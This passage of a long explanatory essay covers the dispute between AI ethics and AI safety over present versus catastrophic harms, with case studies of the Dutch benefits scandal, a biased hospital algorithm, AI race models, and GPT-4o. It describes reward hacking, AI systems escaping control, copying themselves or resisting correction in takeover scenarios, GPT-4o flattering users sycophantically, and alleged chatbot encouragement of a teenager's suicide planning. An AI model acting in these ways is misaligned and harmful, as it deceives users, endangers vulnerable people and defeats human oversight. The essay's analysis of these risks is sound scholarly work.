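# The "address both" reply on present and catastrophic AI harms, and its critics

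## The dispute, the reply and the rejoinder

Two research communities study how artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people. AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use, such as hiring software that rates women lower, face recognition that works badly on some groups, and welfare software that wrongly accuses people of fraud. AI safety centres on making advanced systems reliable and controllable. Many of its members are concerned with catastrophe, meaning mass death, a loss of human control over AI or, at the extreme, human extinction.

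The communities had disagreed for some years before their argument reached the newspapers in 2023. Critics of the catastrophe warnings, most of them close to AI ethics, say they distract from present harms, the damage that deployed AI systems already do. Many safety researchers give the "address both" reply, which is that the two kinds of harm have common causes and remedies, so societies can and should tackle them together. The critics respond that even when people say "both", money, staff, access to decision-makers and the wording of laws mostly follow the catastrophic agenda.

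### Two communities, roughly drawn

AI safety and AI ethics have older roots in technology ethics, science and technology studies and safety engineering. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), they took their present form from the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use. AI safety grew out of the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine more intelligent than people might escape their control. According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this philosophical worry into engineering problems. These include reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, and scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. AI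 ethics came from critical theory, science and technology studies and applied ethics. Since 2018 it has had two main conferences, one on AI, ethics and society and one on fairness, accountability and transparency.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself on the safety side, thought the difference "mostly one of emphasis". He also repeated a joke by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI. In November 2022 Aaronson told an audience that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström found the joke exaggerated, but with more truth in it than he would have liked.

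The labels are simplifications, and many people belong to both communities or to neither. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe the two stereotypes in order to reject them. They argue that the words themselves mislead, because reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the person it harms. People also divide over questions that cut across the camps, such as whether openly released models are dangerous and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. Roytburg and Miller, using keywords, classed 51% of the authors with two or more papers in their sample as mixed, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, judged 95.4% of the papers they classified to be disengaged from the other field. The linguist Emily Bender, in remarks reproduced by OODA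 Loop, objects to talk of a "schism" between the two communities as ahistorical.

### The letters of 2023

The exchange opened in late March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the textbook author Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

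The signatories complained that laboratories were in "an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. Two ideas in that complaint recur throughout the later debate. One is race dynamics, in which competition pushes developers to release sooner and test less than they otherwise would. The other is opacity, the inability of outsiders, and sometimes of developers, to see how a system works or how its makers built and tested it. Besides a pause, the institute wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research.

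The institute's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The four did not welcome the citation, and on 31 March the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published their reply. They agreed with some of the recommendations and pointed out that they had proposed watermarking themselves. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned out these recommendations, and they traced the talk of powerful digital minds to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly when we choose what to do.

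Their sharpest charge was that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The charge is overstated on synthetic media, because the signatories had asked for the watermarks that the four had just endorsed. It is also overstated on power, because the signatories had written that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, a line the four quoted with approval. It holds for exploited workers and stolen data, which the letter does not mention. The four wanted rules that would force companies to disclose training data and model architectures, builders held accountable for what their products put out, and a say for the people whom the systems affect most, from migrants at surveilled borders to gig workers. These demands overlapped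 a good deal with the institute's list, since both sides wanted outside scrutiny and developers held accountable for the damage they do. They disagreed about the reasons for these measures and about which victims to name.

An early form of the "address both" reply appeared on the same day. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff answered "Absolutely not" to their own FAQ question about whether they were unconcerned about present harms. They listed discrimination, misinformation, economic concentration, effects on labour and environmental damage, and called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive challenges". They cited their own record, including their support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. This is some evidence of good faith but, as a self-description, little evidence of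 how the institute divided its effort.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words that proposed no measures. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the two researchers behind the 2026 study of the divide, also signed, as did Marian Croak, a Google vice-president for responsible AI, so support did not split neatly between the camps. The preamble acknowledged a wide range of "important and urgent risks" and described the statement as a way to make the most severe ones easier to discuss.

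Critics repeated the charge of distraction within hours. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, granted part of the point. He said it would be reckless to prioritise present harms exclusively, but "it would also be reckless to ignore them as well". Almost nobody in the dispute would deny either claim, but they leave open how much attention and resources each kind of harm should get.

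### Brauner and Chan's argument

Brauner and Chan (2023) gave a much fuller version of the reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME on 10 August 2023. They disclosed that they had both volunteered to help draft the May statement and collect signatures. They rejected the suspicion that the statement was an industry ploy, since most signatories were academics outside the companies. They took more seriously the objection that extinction risk distracts from present harms, because they heard it most. They answered that present harms and extinction risk "share a common core", and that treating them as rivals makes the common causes harder to tackle.

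One technical root cause, according to Brauner and Chan, is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example was an algorithm meant to allocate health care according to need. It used past spending on care as a stand-in for need, but because of institutional racism less had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. In many such cases, they wrote, companies do not set out to do harm, but the systems they train on vast amounts of data pick up the biases in it.

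The other root cause was competitive pressure combined with limited accountability. Accountability here means the power of someone outside an organisation to demand reasons, impose penalties or obtain redress. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax administration replaced human judgment with risk-profiling software in the name of efficiency, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

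They then considered what could happen if future systems outmatched people at persuasion, planning and inventing new technology. Competing organisations would want to replace expensive workers with them. Competition would also favour quick release over testing, general systems over narrower ones that may be easier to control, and more freedom for systems to act unsupervised. AI systems could gradually come to run a society's most important productive, managerial and military functions. If nobody had learned by then to make them behave as intended, they might pursue goals at odds with humanity's, which could lead to human marginalisation or extinction. On this account, greater capability is the only new condition needed for catastrophe. They cited Hinton's 2023 estimate that AI might broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to twenty years. They argued that twenty years is a short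 time to build international institutions, and that climate policy already deals with air pollution and present disasters while trying to prevent worse ones.

They proposed four remedies:

- Stronger democratic oversight of the supply of computing power and data, so that governments can, for instance, monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and for what purpose.
- Independent third-party audits of AI laboratories, with a standards body, domestic agencies to enforce compliance and an international organisation to set universal standards. Audits had already exposed bias in face recognition, they noted, and might catch a system that subverts human control or copies itself.
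- Meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI at all in very high-risk roles such as lethal autonomous weapons.
- A shift of spending away from making AI smarter and towards making it safer and more transparent and studying its social impacts, with much more public money for groups outside industry, because companies may cut such research when markets turn.

The essay is strongest on accountability. Nobody can make the tax office explain itself or the laboratory slow down, and outside inspectors would help in both cases. The argument for an engineering cause is weaker, because the hospital example can be read in two ways. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers tend to diagnose a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see social arrangements that encode old inequities. Both diagnoses fit the hospital, but the first calls for a better measure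 of need, and the second for giving patients a say in whether a formula should ration care at all. Brauner and Chan themselves conceded that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction risk. They did not say where, or what should happen when the two kinds of work compete.

The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) made the reply on other grounds in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They looked for legal tools that address both present and catastrophic harms. One is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. The same procedure can verify that the model does not produce toxic text and reveal how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Another is liability for downstream harm, since a company that may have to pay has a reason to test carefully.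 They also argued that fear of catastrophe can win over lawmakers who care little about discrimination or privacy, and that a regulator created to address present harms can later take on more advanced systems.

In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby, who has a background in national security, argued for addressing both kinds of risk and wanted the United Nations and the Non-Aligned Movement involved. In passing, she called the organisations that lead on existential risk "well-funded", a term she did not apply to those that lead on near-term harms.

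Proposals to reconcile near-term and long-term concerns predate this dispute. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh stressed the continuities between the two in 2019, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas took up the question in 2021, and the pause letter's first footnote lists a 2022 paper on current AI as a potential contributor to existential risk.

### Three claims in one reply

"Address both" combines three claims, and any of them could hold while the others fail.

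Brauner and Chan argued hardest for the claim that present and catastrophic AI harms share causes. One can test this by tracing how an actual harm came about and checking whether the same fault appears in a credible route to catastrophe. But the fault has to be specific. Weak accountability also plays a part in mining disasters and banking scandals, so finding it behind two AI problems does not show that they are more closely related to each other than to other problems.

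The claim of shared remedies is that a rule or institution that reduces one kind of harm also reduces the other. Assessing it means looking at what a law requires, and of whom. An audit, for example, is an examination against stated criteria by a party other than the one examined. The term covers both a statistical check for bias in a hiring tool and a search for dangerous abilities in a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. These two audits may need different staff, access and laws, so the two kinds of harm could have the same causes without having the same remedy.

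The claim of no displacement is that attention and resources for catastrophic risk do not reduce those for present harms. Häggström noted that if the pool of attention for the social consequences of AI is fixed, ethics loses whatever safety gains, but that alarm about catastrophe might enlarge the pool, and enough of the increase might go to ethics to leave it better off. He rightly called this an empirical question. Brauner and Chan did not address it. They sensibly proposed moving money from work on making AI smarter, but a funder who frees that money must still decide how to split it between safety and ethics.

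### The rejoinder

Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in October 2023 that minimising existing harms by ranking hypothetical existential harms above them "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She was objecting to the ranking, so a safety researcher who sincerely believes that both kinds of harm matter could agree with her entire statement, but would still have to show that resources and attention had not shifted.

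Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied to the one-sentence statement on the day it appeared. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's assistance will be able to do any given harm far earlier than a rogue AI, so the focus on autonomous systems is misplaced. They also argued that the history of technology suggests the gravest dangers come from people who use it to gather power and wealth, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement were best placed to do that. They feared that regulation aimed at future rogue systems would entrench those leaders further. The statement proposes no regulation, so this fear concerns what the executives were asking for elsewhere.

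They also posed a dilemma about urgency. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they believed, as Lazar and colleagues suspected, that the danger lay beyond some unpredictable scientific advance, then risks already causing harm should come first. The dilemma leaves out a middle position. That August, Brauner and Chan argued that the danger may be a decade or two away and that governance may take that long to build. Much of this disagreement is about when the danger will arrive, but Lazar and colleagues also made an argument that does not depend on timing. They asked why anyone should trust us to handle future risks if we will not do the hard work on present ones.

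Their conclusion was closer to the reply than its tone suggests. They wanted institutions that reduce existing risks and leave society well placed to deal with new ones, and they accepted that extreme future risks belong in the conversation, provided that they do not dominate it. An essay in Noema that summer argued similarly that extinction talk could distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, and that work on those problems would also help against longer-term existential risk. This turns the claim of shared causes against the people who usually make it, because if the causes are shared, a funder could address them by working on present harms alone. Even if true, the claim therefore does not settle which work to fund next.

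By 2025 some critics had narrowed their complaint to one of proportion. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch said it took long-term risks seriously but objected to the "outsized attention" that artificial general intelligence receives while highly capable models already need governing. Critics suspect that "both" means in practice what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence, where each community pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other only rhetorically. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn, and not only about AI safety, that at worst people invoke the other side's concerns as cover and change nothing about their own methods or priorities.

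Four kinds of record help show whether both kinds of harm are being addressed. Grants and budgets show how much funders and governments spend on each. Staff lists and publications show who works on what. Access is harder to count, since it includes who gets a seat at summits and hearings and whose experts may examine a model before its release. Anyone can read a statute to see which harms it covers, which developers it binds, and whether an injured person can obtain any remedy under it.

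Evidence that funders spend far more on catastrophic risk than on present harms would support one part of the rejoinder, the charge of endorsing both but acting on one. It would not show that the money came out of work on present harms. To show that, critics would need evidence that alarm about catastrophe made spending on present harms fall, or grow more slowly than it otherwise would have. Buolamwini makes this stronger kind of claim about shifting flows. Bristow and colleagues report that some on the safety side dispute even that there is an imbalance.

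## Opacity and weak accountability: the Dutch benefits scandal

In their TIME essay, Brauner and Chan cited the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal as evidence that present and catastrophic AI harms share root causes. The case is well suited to testing that claim because Dutch investigators documented it down to the entries on a scorecard. Their documents also suggest that software caused less of the damage than the essay implies.

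### How the tax authority scored claims

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. It repays working or studying parents part of the cost of registered day care, from 33.3% for high earners to 96% for low-income households. Toeslagen, the benefits division of the tax authority, pays in advance and works out the final entitlement later, so families may have to repay some of the money. From 2011 politicians pushed Toeslagen to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

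In 2013 Toeslagen began to use what it called a risk classification model. The fullest account is in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, on how Toeslagen used applicants' nationality. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard of a few dozen indicators, each worth a number of points. The indicators included the distance between home and day care, the number of children and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

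Every month the model used the scorecard to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The computer approved low-scoring applications automatically. Toeslagen passed the 100 with the highest scores to caseworkers, who checked them by hand but could not see which indicators had raised the score.

The citizenship indicator recorded only whether a person was Dutch. Dutch citizens with a second passport counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The director of Toeslagen said that being non-Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high one alone. The tax authority says it used the indicator from 2013, though the surviving records cover only March 2016 to October 2018. Toeslagen then dropped it because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict errors,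 not because it was discriminatory.

### From a high score to a debt

A high score could delay a payment and usually led to a letter asking for documents, but it was not itself an accusation. The ruinous consequences came later, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) traces them through the parliamentary inquiry and other official papers.

The caseworker could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. Toeslagen could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future benefits over a missing signature on the day-care contract or one late payment of the parent's own contribution. The bill easily ran to tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled as a fraudster had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000, Toeslagen added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. The parent then had to repay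 the whole sum at once instead of in instalments.

Poor families crossed these thresholds most often, because they received the largest benefits. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some couples divorced. Toeslagen also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave it a reason to collect even when an accusation was wrong.

Parents could hardly contest any of this. When they asked which document was missing or which detail was false, Toeslagen often did not answer. They did not know that a model had picked them out, so they could not argue in court that it discriminated against them. European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but in 2021 Amnesty International read it as covering only decisions made without human involvement. On that reading, the right covered families whose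 claims the computer approved but not those whose claims it sent to a caseworker.

The tax authority also misled its regulator, the data protection authority. In July 2017 its director-general told the regulator that the tax authority held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen corrected these statements almost two years later.

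### Findings, fines and numbers

The data protection authority concluded in 2020 that Toeslagen had broken the law in three ways. It had stored the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, used citizenship in the model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two discriminatory. The finance minister accepted the findings, and in November 2021 the authority fined him €2.75 million. The penalty decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), sets the fine at €750,000 for the stored nationalities and €1 million for each of the discriminatory uses.

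The tax authority was fined a further €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. It had no statutory basis for the list, and much of the information on it was wrong, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*.

The published totals cover different groups of people. The blacklist held 270,000 names, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). In May 2018, the benefits system held second-nationality data on 1.4 million people. Nobody knows exactly how many families Toeslagen wrongly pursued, but Amnesty International reported that 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by mid-2021. Of these, 19,000 had received at least €30,000 each in compensation, or at least €570 million in total, about two hundred times the first fine. By then a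 parliamentary committee had called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet had resigned over it in January 2021.

### Which causes were at work

Brauner and Chan wrote that the tax administration had replaced human judgment with AI. This is accurate for the low-scoring claims, which nobody looked at, but misleading for the families who suffered, since a caseworker reviewed their files and civil servants decided to call them fraudsters.

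The model also seems to have selected too few claims to explain the scale of the harm. At 100 claims a month, it would have selected at most 7,600 between January 2013 and April 2019, the date of the last scorecard that investigators obtained. The true number may be higher, because the figure of 100 comes from a staff member and Toeslagen also said that in principle it checked every claim scoring above 0.8. Still, Amnesty International, which has reason to stress the algorithm's role, called it a "small but important" part of the scandal. Civil servants did much of the ethnic profiling with database searches and spreadsheets. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

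The engineering cause given in the TIME essay, that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, fits the Dutch case badly. As far as the documents show, the model worked as its owners intended, ranking claims by their resemblance to past errors. Toeslagen had included citizenship on purpose, citing the findings of earlier checks. The officials' mistake was to consider these aims acceptable.

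Competitive pressure does not fit the case either, because no other agency was racing to score Dutch childcare claims. The pressure came from politicians who wanted fraud stopped and from the demand that the checks pay for themselves. Describing both that demand and a laboratory's rush to release a model as "pressure to cut corners" is too general to identify a common fault.

Opacity and weak accountability describe the Dutch case well. Parents, caseworkers, journalists and the regulator could not see how the selection worked, and for years nobody outside the tax authority could make it explain itself. In 2016 and 2017 four advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble, but their warnings had no effect. A frontier laboratory that tested its models in secret and gave regulators false answers would be opaque and unaccountable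 in the same way. The case therefore supports a narrower version of the shared-cause claim, one that concerns institutions and has little to do with how AI works.

### The hospital algorithm and misspecified objectives

The health-care algorithm in the same essay is closer to an engineering problem. US hospitals use such algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health-care costs without using race as an input, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need.

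At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This happened because the score predicted costs, and Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had had equal chances, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those put forward instead of 17.7%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

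Safety researchers would recognise the algorithm's objective as badly specified, since the algorithm did well on its measure but failed at its purpose. The citizenship indicator shows the same error to a lesser degree. Foreign parents qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the data protection authority objected that citizenship alone does not establish whether they do. It suggested an indicator that would also count EU citizens registered in a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with valid residence permits.

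But the resemblance is limited in ways that matter for the "address both" reply. The gap between cost and need was in the data before anyone trained the algorithm, and the algorithm did not widen it. Safety researchers fear systems that search for ways to score well, because a more capable system finds more ways to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose, and may come to resist correction. The hospital's software could not search for anything. Outsiders found the error once they compared its scores with patients' health, and changing the target removed most of it. The study supports the catastrophic scenario by showing that a bad stand-in can go unnoticed in a widely used product, but it provides little evidence about whether people could still fix a bad objective in a system that acts on its own.

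### Which remedies would have caught the failures

The claim that present and catastrophic AI harms share remedies should be tested by asking whether anyone would have found these failures sooner if each proposed measure had been in force.

A public register of government algorithms would have helped in the Netherlands, provided someone could check its entries. Amnesty International wants governments to publish the purpose, design assumptions, training data and accuracy of every algorithm they use in decisions, along with how staff use its predictions and how people can seek redress. An honest entry would have listed citizenship among the indicators, which lawyers and journalists could have challenged years earlier. But Toeslagen would have written the entry, and its parent organisation gave the regulator false answers when asked directly. A register would probably have failed in the hospital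 case, because "predicts future health-care costs" sounds harmless and the choice of target was no secret.

A right to an explanation would have had similarly mixed results. A Dutch parent who learned that foreign citizenship had added to her score could have gone to court, but an explanation of the caseworker's decision, starting with which signature was missing, would have helped her more. A patient whom the hospital passed over might have learned that the algorithm expected her care to cost little. That explanation would have been true, but she could not have detected bias from it, because bias appears only when someone compares large groups of patients.

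Outside audits have the best support, since outsiders with access to records eventually uncovered both failures. But auditors need strong powers. The Dutch regulator received its first warning in April 2017, visited Toeslagen's offices two years later and reported in July 2020. The citizenship indicator had already gone by the time of the visit. The people who prompted the inquiry had not needed to see the model. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, traced the inquiry to complaints from a childminding agency in Eindhoven, which had discovered a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities, and from a day-care centre in Almere where half the parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin. An audit before 2013, with a duty to publish, might have kept citizenship out of the model, but it would not have stopped Toeslagen from reclaiming a family's entire benefit over one signature.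 That would have required changing the harsh rules or officials' rigid reading of the law.

Brauner and Chan also recommended meaningful human oversight, and the Dutch case shows that human review alone is not enough. A human reviewed every flagged claim without knowing why it had been flagged. On Amnesty International's reading, parents lost their legal right to an explanation because of that review.

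The measures designed for frontier models would not have caught the failures of the Dutch model or the hospital algorithm. A compute threshold imposes duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model, and a scorecard with a few dozen indicators needs a tiny fraction of that amount. Testers who look for dangerous capabilities check whether a model can help make weapons, break into computers or evade human control, and both systems would have passed. A government could therefore adopt every measure of this kind without making another benefits scandal less likely. Power to compel documents from whoever runs a system is the remedy that plausibly serves both agendas.

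### Harms that accumulate

A stronger form of the shared-cause claim holds that present harms can themselves lead to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2025) argues for this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which contrasts decisive risk, an abrupt disaster caused by an uncontrollable superintelligence or something similar, with accumulative risk. On the accumulative view, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and violations of rights interact and wear down a society's institutions. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

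Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a related path in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. As AI takes over their work, people lose this influence over institutions without any machine seizing power, and losses in one sphere speed up losses in the others. On this account, the Dutch civil servants matter even though many of them behaved badly. Amnesty International lists whistle-blowers among the people who raised the alarm, and a fully automated Toeslagen would have employed fewer people who could have raised it.

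Sceptics can object that this redefines catastrophe instead of finding a common cause. If the word covers any lasting decay of institutions, then welfare scandals are catastrophic risks by definition, and the "address both" reply assumes the link it was supposed to demonstrate. The objection is fair against loose uses of the idea but less fair against Kasirzadeh, who keeps the usual end point, a collapse that humanity cannot reverse, and changes only the path to it. She and Kulveit and colleagues still need evidence that harms of this size add up. Societies absorb many scandals, and nobody has identified the point at which the damage becomes irreversible.

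The Dutch case partly supports both sides. Parliament investigated, a cabinet fell, the regulator imposed fines and the state began to pay compensation, so the institutions did recover, but late and after families had suffered greatly. Yet Amnesty International found in October 2021 that the government had introduced no binding duty to disclose its algorithms or assess their effect on human rights. Agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia still used algorithms to detect benefit fraud some four years after the scandal, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, and NGOs and journalists said that these systems appeared to flag certain groups disproportionately. In May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination. The harm keeps recurring, as the accumulative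 view would predict, but a society can suffer the same harm repeatedly without moving closer to collapse.

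## Competition: the release of GPT-4o and the agent incidents of 2026

The benefits scandal could not test competitive pressure, the other root cause that Brauner and Chan named, because the Dutch tax authority had no competitors. AI companies compete openly for very large sums. If competition led one company to release a chatbot that harmed its users, and could lead another to build a system it cannot control, then present and catastrophic harms would share a cause in a fairly strict sense. Showing this requires a mechanism by which competition lowers safety, and evidence that the mechanism operated in real cases.

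### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models such a mechanism as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

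A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is how much less the team values a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin D. The trailing team can still win by taking fewer precautions, but it must set its safety just over D below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth about s − D to the trailing team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the trailing team then gets 1 − e. Overtaking is the better choice only if s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is more than 1,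 without giving the trailing team a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader sets its safety at 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5 instead, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance falls to 60%. The leader would prefer complete safety in both cases, but it takes risks because a close rival would otherwise overtake it with even fewer precautions.

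More competitors generally increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over teams with randomly drawn capabilities. If capability and precautions matter about equally to the score and e = 1, their formulas give a 67% chance of disaster for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 83% for five. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the figures are 50% and 80%. Telling rivals how close they are to each other can therefore make the race more dangerous, which complicates the case for openness that came out of the Dutch scandal. An inspector can avoid this conflict by reporting on a developer's precautions and keeping its capabilities confidential.

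The model also assumes that a disaster hurts all firms equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm receives zero after one. In another race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer that ignored safety. Neither assumption fits a chatbot that harms one of its users while its maker carries on as before. If the developer doesn't have to pay for that harm, overtaking is always worth more than losing, and precautions in the two-team case fall to zero. Legal liability would make the developer bear some of the cost. On this reasoning, a race threatens users more readily than it threatens everyone, because developers have some stake in avoiding a catastrophe that would harm them too.

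That stake may not restrain them much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a failure hurts every player. The chance of a harmful, irreversible mistake is ordinarily a reason to wait, but in this model the fear of coming second outweighs it, and the players race however large the catastrophe would be.

These models all describe what rational competitors would do under simple rules. Real companies release products repeatedly, lose customers over bad ones and can fix them, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume one prize and one chance. Their result shows that the race explanation is coherent, but showing that competition did lower safety requires evidence about particular companies.

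### What OpenAI did with GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handled text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported employees' complaints that the company had squeezed its testing for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Post's account supports the claim that haste reduced safety work, but longer testing for those risks would probably have revealed little about how the model would talk to a suicidal teenager over many weeks.

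The day after the launch, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team on controlling future systems, announced that they were leaving. Leike wrote a few days later that safety had taken second place to products. He was speaking of a pattern over years and did not say that anyone had mishandled GPT-4o in particular. (OpenAI then dissolved the team, one of several such closures at AI companies.)

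Three weeks after the release, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter asking for protection when they warn the public. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Barrabi, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, New York Post, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, said the company and others had bought into the "move fast and break things" approach. The employees listed the spread of misinformation and worsening inequality among the risks, and so connected commercial pressure with the kinds of harm AI ethics studies.

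In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback and had released the update even though some testers felt something was off. The episode comes closer to showing an engineering cause common to both kinds of harm than anything in the Dutch case. Like the hospital algorithm, a model trained to please people can score well on its measure while harming their interests. But OpenAI's explanation was about what it measured and whose judgement it trusted, and a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

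### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to their lawyers' announcement, Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). They also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become and let them continue, putting engagement and session length ahead of his safety. Their lawyer Jay Edelson told Fortune (2025) that the case would address whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous version "to try to win the AI race".

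OpenAI filed its answer that November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI added that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a passage in which OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product.

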